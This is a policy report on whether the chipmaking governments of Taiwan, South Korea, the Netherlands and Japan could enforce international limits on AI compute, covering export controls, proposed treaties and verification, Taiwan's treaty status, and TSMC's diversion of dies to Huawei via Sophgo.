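# Could Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan Enforce Limits on AI Computing Power?

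## How AI chips are made and how exports are licensed

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, and their number and speed largely determine how big a model a company can train. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would set a compute limit, which is a ceiling on this computing power. One place to enforce such a limit is the chip industry, because it relies on a small number of companies. A Taiwanese company manufactures most of the processors, and two South Korean companies make most of the memory that sits beside them. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and many of the materials.

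The governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan already restrict what these companies may sell abroad, but nearly all of those restrictions apply to China, Russia and named buyers. A compute limit would require the governments to hold back, or at least count, chips bound for ordinary customers in friendly countries, especially the United States. Whether they could do that depends on who handles a chip at each step and what each government can legally forbid.

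### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, is a fairly typical AI chip. Nvidia designs it in California but has no factory to make it. The company designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *Article VI*, the notes to one article of a draft AI treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the rest.

Nvidia sends the finished design as a file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. For the H200 this is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints many copies of the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and each copy is a die. An H200 contains one logic die, which does the calculating, and six stacks of memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the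 second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those figures include many cheap chips. According to the notes to the draft treaty, TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips is around 90%, and most AI chips come from versions of a single manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants run. Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest "2-nanometre" class to market before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but those were processors for PCs and phones and did not weaken TSMC's dominance in AI chips.

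TSMC in turn depends on its suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Many of the machines that coat, etch, clean and inspect the wafer come from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and many others come from Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron. Japanese chemical companies also make much of the light-sensitive coating that lithography needs.

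High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is supplied separately from the processor, consists of memory chips stacked so that data can reach the processor quickly. SK Hynix of South Korea held 50% of this market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so the two Korean companies' combined share rose only from 79% to 83%, even though Samsung's more than doubled. SK Hynix names Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, alongside Nvidia's, as users of one recent generation of HBM, so competing designs use the same memory.

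Packaging then joins the logic die and the memory stacks on a common base. TSMC does much of this itself in Taiwan, and specialist companies such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States do some of the packaging and testing. Server makers, the largest of which are Taiwanese (Foxconn and Quanta, for example), build the finished chips into racks of computers at plants in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere. The racks then go to data centres, the biggest of which belong to American cloud companies.

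Logic dies, memory and packaging have all been scarce, and IFP points out that older and newer Nvidia chips compete for much the same supply of each. A shortage of any one limits the output of finished chips, even when there is spare capacity for the other two.

The four governments' position is strong now but may weaken if a second supply chain develops, and China is the main place where one could. IFP estimated in December 2025 that Chinese AI chip production would be only 1–2% of American production in 2026, because China could make so few advanced dies and HBM stacks. But the Chinese memory maker CXMT's share of the market for ordinary memory rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint.

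### Measuring a chip

Anyone who wants to limit chips needs a number for how powerful a chip is. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

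MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each of these as two operations on their data sheets, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the advertised speed. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together, and if it works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. TPP is based on the speed of "dense" calculations, not the higher speed manufacturers often advertise for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros.

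*BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports that the H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its MacTOPS value is half that, 494.75, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The formula includes bit length so that the TPP stays the same for 8-bit numbers, on which the chip runs twice as fast.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. The H200's TPP is more than three times the first TPP threshold and almost ten times the second. TPP does not measure memory speed, which often matters more than calculation speed when running a trained model. BIS has since used memory bandwidth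 as a second test in one of its rules.

Because the TPP of different chips can be added together, a government can also use it to set a quota. The AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 US rule that the Commerce Department declined to enforce from that May, exempted small buyers. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let a single buyer receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H200s.

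### What the foundry does not see

Nvidia buys the wafers from TSMC and sells the finished chips. A data centre buys the chips from Nvidia or from a server maker, and normally has no contract with TSMC. A foundry that checks its customers is therefore checking chip designers.

A foundry knows who placed the order, how many wafers it made, how large the die is and roughly how many transistors it has, which is enough to recognise a likely AI chip. In the October 2023 rules, BIS told foundries to look further into any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. TPP is harder to determine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained at the time that foundries had no technology for working out TPP from a design file and relied mainly on what the customer told them. TPP can also change after the wafer leaves the plant. Testing and packaging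 often reduce a die's performance, so a package with one die may have a lower TPP than the bare die had, while a package with several dies has a higher TPP than any one of them. A later American regulation, the Foundry Due Diligence rule, deals with part of this problem.

The foundry does not ordinarily record who ends up using the chip, how many other chips are installed alongside it or what they compute. How much that matters depends on what an agreement limits.

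### Four forms of compute limit

A per-chip limit caps the power of any single chip, say at a TPP of 4,800. The designer controls whether a chip complies, and a packaging or testing company can measure the chip's power. A foundry can refuse a design that exceeds the limit, to the extent that it can trust the designer's figures. Buyers can get around the limit by connecting more of the weaker chips, so IFP treats the power of one chip as a poor guide where networking is easy.

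A per-cluster limit applies to all the chips connected together at one site, so the natural place to apply it is the data centre. *Article V* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a design of this general kind, since it would gather chips into declared facilities where inspectors could monitor them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes inspectors who count chips on site and chips that confirm their own location remotely. The second method would involve the manufacturers, because the designer would have to include the feature and the foundry would have to build it. Server makers could report how many machines they delivered and where.

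A limit per training run caps the total number of operations used to train one model. Suppose 10,000 H200s run for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. They perform 10,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A thousand H200s could perform the same number in 900 days, and the 10,000 could instead train a hundred small models in the 90 days. Nothing in a factory's records distinguishes these cases, so someone has to monitor the data centre or the developer. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow an international body to monitor a run and order a pause.

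A production quota caps how many AI chips, or how much total TPP, the industry makes in a year. This form of limit suits the supply chain best because the foundry can limit wafers, the memory makers can limit HBM, and packaging companies can limit finished units. ASML could withhold machines, but that would only slow the growth of capacity, since machines already installed would keep running.

### Lists, licences and end-use statements

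The four governments have export controls, but none has a law written for limits on computing power. An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given destination or buyer, and most trade doesn't need one. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the main reasons a licence can be required.

The first is a control list, which describes goods by their technical properties. A listed good can still be sold, depending partly on its destination. CSET worked through examples under the American rules of October 2023, using the H100, an earlier chip with the same logic die as the H200. A shipment to China needed a licence and would probably not get one. A shipment to a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia also needed a licence but would probably get it. Officials would decide case by case on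 a shipment to a German subsidiary of China's Tencent. A German company buying the chip for use in Germany needed no licence, and a compute limit would have to cover that kind of sale.

Most allied export control lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on which civilian goods with military uses to control. Every member, including Russia, must consent to adding an item, and the process can take up to three years. Members can also add items to their own national lists without the group's consent, as the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking machines in 2023.

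An entity list names particular buyers, and a sale to them needs a licence even when the same sale to other buyers would not. A catch-all control requires the seller to apply for a licence for unlisted goods when the intended use or the user raises concern. In allied countries that concern is nearly always weapons of mass destruction or military use, though CSIS thinks EU law may apply more broadly. An American company training a commercial model would not ordinarily trigger either control.

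Exporters ask buyers for an end-use statement, a signed declaration of what the goods are for. Its accuracy depends on the buyer's honesty, and it covers only the buyer's plans at the time of signing. One commenter on BIS's 2022 rules complained that a Chinese computer could be below the "supercomputer" threshold when the exporter made the sale, then be quietly expanded past it with other suppliers' parts. BIS replied that it encouraged end-use statements but did not expect one from every computer user in China, and that exporters should weigh all the information they had. A cluster limit that relied on statements made at the time of sale would have the same problem.

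### The Foreign Direct Product Rule

Export law normally covers goods that leave the country that made the law. The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends American law to goods made in other countries, even if they never enter the United States. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains several versions of the rule. Coverage under the advanced computing version, as it stood in November 2024, depends on three questions.

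- How did the manufacturer make the item? The rule covers a direct product of certain American technology or software. It also covers anything from a plant in which a "major component" is itself such a product, and a major component is any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.
- What is the item? It has to be on the American list of advanced chips and computers, or be related technology.
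- Where is it going? The seller has to know that it is bound for one of some 45 destinations, China among them, or for a company with its headquarters in China or another place under an American arms embargo.

Washington can give instructions to foundries in Taiwan and Korea because its export rule covers foreign chips made with American machines or design software. Every advanced plant uses both, so the rule can apply to practically every advanced chip. A foundry that ignored it would risk penalties and, worse for its business, the loss of machines and spare parts that it cannot replace. In December 2024 BIS added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the Korean memory makers' main AI product, and created new versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment. One of these covers foreign machines that contain any American-origin chip, and CSIS reads the definition of such chips as broad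 enough to include almost every chip in the world.

CSIS found that no allied government has a meaningful equivalent. ASML's machines print nearly all advanced AI chips, but Dutch law does not control who buys those chips.

The third question is the obstacle for a compute limit. An H200 that TSMC makes for an American data centre passes the first two tests but fails the third, so this version of the rule does not apply to it. Washington could widen the list of destinations by regulation, as the AI Diffusion Framework did for most of the world before the government dropped it. But that would be an American decision, since the FDPR gives Taipei and Seoul no power of their own. However, Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress unless the allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment cooperate.

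### Power over exports and power over production

The powers described so far are all powers over exports, which let a government stop an item from reaching a particular destination or buyer. A power over production would let a government order TSMC to make fewer AI wafers this year, or SK Hynix to stop a memory line, whoever the customer was. The American statute authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, but not manufacture.

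A government can still use a licence to influence production. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case, after previously refusing them almost automatically. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the applicant to certify that the order will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users, and limits shipments to China to half of what the company ships to customers in the United States. Nvidia's licence thus depends partly on how TSMC allocates its production lines. The condition works only because Nvidia wants the licence. A designer that sells only to American customers never applies for one, so its orders are not subject to the condition.

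In Taiwan, the power to refuse exports could in practice come close to the power to limit production. The island exports most of the AI hardware it makes, so a government that refused licences for every destination would soon leave the plants with nowhere to send most of their output. Taiwanese law would first have to allow the government to refuse exports to friendly buyers. Licensing would also leave practical gaps. A wafer that goes from a TSMC plant to a TSMC packaging line in Taiwan crosses no border, so the first exporter may be a server maker with no say over how many dies TSMC produces. Taiwanese licences for chip exports would also not cover the advanced chips TSMC makes in Arizona.

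By controlling exports of chipmaking equipment, the Dutch and Japanese governments in effect control other countries' future chip production. The notes to the draft treaty recommend treating this equipment more strictly than chips because an AI chip is typically useful for a few years, while a plant can keep making new ones for many.

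## What proposed AI agreements would ask of chipmakers

No international agreement limits AI computing power. Governments reached two agreements on AI in November 2026, but nothing in the reported commitments would cap chip production. In Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of major military decisions involving AI, though neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed shortly before that meeting, covers the AI supply chain and aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries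 sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

Japan and South Korea signed the declaration, but Taiwan did not. An American official expected the Netherlands to join a week later, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report.

The detailed plans for a compute limit come from researchers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Six would track chip production, three would send inspectors into chip plants, and only two would cap how many chips the industry makes.

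### A draft led by Washington and Beijing

One of those two is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It shares much of its wording with the draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty aims to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task until they can do so safely.

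An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, but either council member could veto its decisions. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would therefore at first enforce rules set by two other governments, although Scher and colleagues expect that the council may later admit states with particular leverage over AI.

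The draft's basic limit is on training runs. It bans any new run above 10²⁴ operations and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve permitted runs above 10²² operations, while smaller runs need no approval. Ten thousand H200s running for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 30 times the limit for a new run. Much existing training also exceeds that limit. DeepSeek-V3, for example, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

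Governments would also have to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft rates one H100 at a TPP of 15,840, which puts the limit for 16 at 253,440. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 exceeds that. The number 16 follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so an undeclared cluster of that size would be of little use for a banned run.

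Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Any transfer of AI chips, even within one country, would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

The article on chip production is meant to prevent hidden clusters from growing with newly made chips. Monitoring would run from the manufacture of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips were in a declared facility. It would therefore include movements within Taiwan, which export licences do not cover. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap total annual production at a level that allows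 for the replacement of old chips and modest growth.

The rules for machines are stricter than those for chips. Chip sales between member countries have a presumption of approval, but sales of equipment for making AI chips need the consensus of the Executive Council, even within one country. Both Washington and Beijing would have to agree before ASML could deliver a lithography machine to TSMC. The definition of equipment includes lithography, etching, testing and packaging machines, but does not mention spare parts or repair visits. Sales of AI chips or equipment to non-members have a presumption of denial. Even ordinary chips would need authorisation for export to non-members if they were made with 28-nanometre technology, which is more than a decade old, or anything more advanced.

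Another article restricts research on more powerful AI chips and on better ways to make them. The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which only to monitor. This article could cover TSMC's next manufacturing process, SK Hynix's next memory and ASML's next machine, and it might matter more to these companies than a production cap.

### Inspectors at the plants

Scher and colleagues leave the methods of inspection to an unwritten annex. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes part of what it might contain. In their scheme, inspectors check whether a plant has the capacity it declares, whether it makes or distributes chips without authorisation, and whether it builds in any control features the parties have agreed on. They use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. *Technical Requirements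 for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds two possible rules for them to check, a cap on the number of chips and a list of authorised designs. If a plant has to close, satellite images and its electricity use can show that it stays closed.

At a foundry, inspectors would have to distinguish AI chips from the phone and PC processors made on the same lines. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could identify AI chips by their large memory capacity and matrix-multiplication circuits, but concede that a chip's exterior reveals little about its function, so inspectors would probably need to see design data. Inspection would be simpler at a memory plant. Each H200 uses six stacks of HBM, so 600,000 stacks should correspond to about 100,000 chips. The accuracy of any such count depends on production losses.

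ASML and Tokyo Electron make chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips, so inspectors there would presumably check which machines the company had delivered and to which plants. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking this equipment alongside chips. They think a secret plant for advanced AI chips is not feasible today, but would become more feasible if a limit ever had to cover much smaller amounts of computing power.

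The closest arms-control precedent in the draft is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years it let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh vehicles and x-ray some of them, but they needed to check only vehicles big enough to carry a missile. Gate inspections would be much less effective at a TSMC plant because a valuable batch of AI dies fits in a briefcase, so inspectors would have to rely on checks inside the plant.

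### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a lighter arrangement called the Secure Chips Agreement. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may not export nuclear material to countries that lack international safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an international AI agency had found that the country complied with the agency's rules. A compliant country could buy as many chips as it liked, so the agreement would enforce a compute limit only if the agency's rules included one.

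Belfield would build the system in four stages. In the first, each chip would get a unique identity number, and companies would report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC is the only one of the six based in the four countries, and neither the Korean memory makers nor the toolmakers would report.

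The next stage would be a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at each moment. The last recorded holder would be held responsible for a missing chip, which would give every company a reason to check the company it passes chips to. Auditors would visit randomly chosen firms, from fabs to data centres. Checking only some of the chips would be enough, because a very large training run needs so many that random checks would probably find some missing if anyone diverted them. Later, manufacturers would have to build in security features, which could include location verification. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme only in the final stage.

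This proposal would require much less of chipmakers than the MIRI draft, and most of it extends existing export controls. It would work best if the United States helped enforce it. If the agency found that the United States had broken the rules, Taiwan and South Korea would have to act against the home country of their main customers, without the American controls that the scheme is built on.

### Which stage to control

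In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine which kinds of agreement governments could verify, without advocating one treaty. They judge that nobody can yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Meanwhile, strict control of one earlier stage can make the later ones easier to govern. Their least speculative example is control over AI hardware and the technology for making it, which affects who can reach a given level of capability. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because many data centres do not train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

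Controls at an early stage are also imprecise, because a foundry does not see what its chips are later used to compute. Harack and colleagues conclude that such controls cannot solve every problem, even if they strongly shape the industry.

The choice of enforcement also affects what inspectors have to verify. If chips work only with a digital licence that expires, enforcement happens before the computation, and someone must confirm at the factory that every chip has a working lock. A production quota requires an accurate count of chips instead. Location matters too, because a country that leaves an agreement may seize whatever is on its territory. That risk is another argument for the draft's strict rule on equipment sales.

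Whatever the verification method, it is hard to prove that there is no undeclared production. A government can open a plant's production records to inspectors without showing that no second set of records or second plant exists. Harack and colleagues treat this as a general difficulty of verification. It is less severe for advanced foundries than for data centres, because a modern fab is very hard to hide.

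### Four duties for a host government

Taken together, the proposals would require a government that hosts chipmakers to do four things.

- Report. The government would make foundries, memory makers and packaging companies disclose how many AI chips or HBM stacks they produced and who received them. Toolmakers would disclose their deliveries of machines.
- Admit inspectors. It would give foreign or international inspectors a legal right to enter private plants, see records and question staff.
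- Refuse orders. It would forbid a company to make chips above a quota, to an unauthorised design or in a plant that inspectors cannot track, even if the customer is lawful and friendly.
- Stop shipments. It would hold back chips, memory or machines that had no authorisation, including those bound for allied countries or for another plant at home.

Belfield's agreement requires the reports, the audits and, as a final step, the power to stop shipments. The MIRI draft requires all three and also requires chipmakers to refuse some orders. Export licensing mainly helps with stopping shipments. Refusing orders involves control over production and is the hardest of the four duties to fit into existing law.

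In some countries, signing a treaty would not create these powers. Scher and colleagues cite two American examples. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private companies, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. The four chipmaking governments might similarly need new laws, or at least a broad interpretation of existing ones.

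### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the two countries on the Executive Council do not want this agreement, as Scher and colleagues concede. They propose preparing a text now and approaching the agreement in stages. In their example, Washington and Beijing would start with joint declarations and voluntary disclosures about chips, and would negotiate production monitoring only in the third stage. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that drafting is pointless, but it gives Taipei or Seoul little reason to impose costs on their biggest companies before Washington and Beijing act.

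Production controls also do not affect chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners but identified facilities housing only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the permitted amount of computing power shrinks. They think halting new production looks feasible because the supply chain is concentrated. However, they assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are likely to matter most to a host government.

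Belfield is less worried about existing chips, since AI companies need each new generation to stay competitive. Limiting new chips would constrain a company that wants to lead the market, but would work less well against a government that wants one dangerous model and is willing to train it slowly.

Better algorithms are a more serious threat to any limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do after two and a half years what 16 can do now. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, which they call controversial and normally a bad idea. Without the research restrictions, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and a chip quota set this year would soon permit much more capability than intended.

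Companies would worry that inspections could expose their secrets. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason. To protect secrets at data centres, Belfield suggests inspecting only the largest, and perhaps checking only a random sample of chips or racks for tampering. A foundry would be harder to protect this way. TSMC holds the confidential designs of competing customers, and much of the company's value comes from its manufacturing methods.

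Belfield also considers the objections that the Secure Chips Agreement would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, divide the world into countries that may have advanced AI and countries that may not, and antagonise China. Belfield replies, roughly, that present export controls already do all three, while the agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way back in. This reply is fair for China but weaker for countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips and could lose access they now have. The MIRI draft handles China differently, by making it a founding member whose own chip plants would be open to monitoring.

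Any member could eventually withdraw from an agreement. Scher and Thiergart admit in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that shared export controls are difficult to protect against a country that later decides to break them. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and its production cap would keep any country from stockpiling large numbers of chips before leaving. If tracking failed altogether, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the plants to confirm that they were making only other kinds of chips.

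### Taiwan's place in a treaty

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but cannot join most treaties, because the United Nations and nearly all governments do not recognise it as a state. This status keeps Taiwan out of multilateral non-proliferation treaties, according to a January 2014 White House message to Congress, and out of all four multilateral export control groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement.

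Taiwan's disputed status creates a practical problem for the MIRI draft, which sets a presumption of denial for equipment sales to non-members. If the parties treated Taiwan as an ordinary non-member, ASML would normally be unable to sell machines to TSMC. If they treated it as part of China, Beijing would be responsible for declaring and inspecting TSMC's plants, which Taipei would not accept. The treaty would need a special arrangement for Taiwan, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying one that already covers its nuclear power plants.

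That arrangement began with an American condition. Under a 1955 agreement, the United States supplied nuclear equipment and material to Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, for peaceful use only, and had the right to check. The two governments later handed the checking to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The three-way agreement still in use dates from December 1971, the year in which Taiwan left both the United Nations and the IAEA. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out the procedure:

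1. Washington and Taipei jointly notify the IAEA of a transfer, normally within two weeks of the goods' arrival.
2. Within 30 days the IAEA either enters the goods in an inventory or replies that it cannot safeguard them.
3. IAEA inspectors check the listed items, and any nuclear material that Taiwan produces with them goes on the list too.
4. The United States suspends its own inspection rights for as long as an item is on the list. If the IAEA can no longer do the job, the item comes off and the American rights revive.

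Congress kept the agreement in force through the Taiwan Relations Act after the United States ended diplomatic recognition of Taiwan in 1979. New agreements go through the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, which do much of the work of embassies. The arrangement also grew to let Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain supply Taiwan by having their goods count as American, and Taipei agreed to treat all nuclear material and equipment on the island the same way, whatever its origin. In 1998 Taipei accepted the IAEA's more intrusive Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters, before most IAEA members had done so. Inspectors still make routine and unannounced visits, according to *IAEA*, a page that Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission updated in December 2025.

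Taiwan's nuclear record is good but not perfect. The State Department assessment that the White House sent to Congress acknowledges widely reported concerns about the direction of Taiwan's nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s, when inspections were already in place, but describes the programme's later conduct as without blemish.

A chip version could work similarly. The two offices would sign an agreement applying the limit in Taiwan, and a third agreement would let the new technical body list and inspect TSMC's plants. Taiwan's status therefore need not prevent inspections, but the chip case differs from the nuclear one in two important ways. First, the United States supplied the reactors and could make inspection a condition of supply, whereas Taiwan supplies AI chips to American companies. Washington's nearest equivalent is its control over the American machines and software in TSMC's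 plants, which helps only if Washington supports the limit. Second, Beijing would have a veto over the technical body and would do its own verification alongside the Americans. Taipei has accepted IAEA inspectors for decades, but admitting Chinese inspectors to its most valuable company would be a much greater demand.

The World Trade Organization offers another model. Its founding agreement opens membership to states and to any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy. Taiwan joined as such a territory in 2002. A chip agreement with a similar clause could make Taiwan a full member without settling whether it is a country. China would have to accept the clause, as it did when it joined the WTO a few weeks before Taiwan. Taiwan's WTO membership could also complicate a chip agreement, because WTO rules forbid most quantitative limits on exports. Taipei would probably have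 to justify a chip quota under the exception for national security.

Taiwan can also follow rules that it did not help make. The White House message notes that Taiwan has voluntarily committed itself to the main non-proliferation treaties. In a side letter to the 2014 nuclear agreement, it also promised to follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of the four groups it cannot join. It could adopt an agreed list of AI chips and machines in the same way, without anyone's permission. That would help it stop shipments but would not provide for inspections, so other governments would have to rely on Taipei's own account of what its plants were making.

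## How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

Most of the proposed agreements would rely on foundries to know what they are making and for whom. The best-known failure of a foundry's customer checks happened at TSMC. In 2023 and 2024, it made AI dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Very large numbers of those dies seem to have ended up in AI processors from Huawei, which American rules had barred TSMC from supplying since 2020.

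### From the orders to the discovery

Huawei makes phones, telecoms equipment and the Ascend series of AI processors, a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The United States put Huawei on its entity list in 2019 and a year later cut it off from chips made with American technology, according to Fortune (2024). TSMC, which had been making chips for Huawei, then stopped taking new orders from it. In October 2022 the United States also restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, so TSMC needed an American licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China, even one with no links to Huawei.

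Sophgo was not on the entity list when it placed its orders. John Moolenaar (2026), chairman of the House Select Committee on China, told the Commerce Department in an August 2026 letter that Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, he wrote that this happened in 2023 and 2024 and involved roughly $500 million worth of wafers.

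TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B in the autumn of 2024 and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, according to Reuters in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2025). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In October it told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted company might have obtained one type of chip that TSMC had made for a customer.

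Accounts differ slightly on the order of events. Reuters says the suspension came after the TechInsights finding, while Taipei Times (2025) says the two happened at about the same time and attributes the suspension to TSMC's own discovery of where the chips had gone. In both accounts, TSMC's routine checks did not stop the orders before the dies reached Huawei.

Both Chinese companies deny the story. Sophgo said in October 2024 that it had no business relationship with Huawei and had given TSMC evidence of this. Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market, according to Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. That denial is hard to reconcile with the fact that a laboratory has taken a 910B apart. The evidence against Sophgo is less direct. It consists of the matching die, anonymous sources and the US government's later decision to blacklist the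 company. No regulator appears to have published a full account.

### The investigation so far

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of the seven-nanometre class or better that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the entity list, the same day it announced tougher rules on how foundries check their customers, as Taipei Times reported.

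The US government has been much slower to decide what TSMC should pay. Reuters' anonymous sources said in April 2025 that the penalty could be $1 billion or more, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Twice Moolenaar's $500 million is $1 billion, so the widely reported figure looks like the legal maximum rather than a forecast. In the closest precedent, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei. That was about 27% of the sales, and the same percentage of $500 million would be about $136 million.

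No charge, fine or settlement seems to have become public by late November 2026, two years after the discovery. The department usually opens a penalty case with a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond. Tyson, in *Taiwan bans chip exports to Huawei, SMIC*, wrote as if the United States were already imposing the fine, but this seems to be a mistake. Moolenaar still called the $1 billion penalty "potential" in his letter of August 2026. TSMC's annual report for 2025, from early 2026, describes continuing cooperation with the authorities and lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding.

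### How many dies Huawei received

Published estimates range from about two million dies to nearly three million. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, gave the highest estimate, telling Reuters that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei. In a March 2025 report, Gregory Allen of CSIS put the number of Ascend 910B dies at more than two million. Tyson gives two million, without a source. Moolenaar's letter refers to "millions", and a July 2026 letter from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, refers to "potentially millions".

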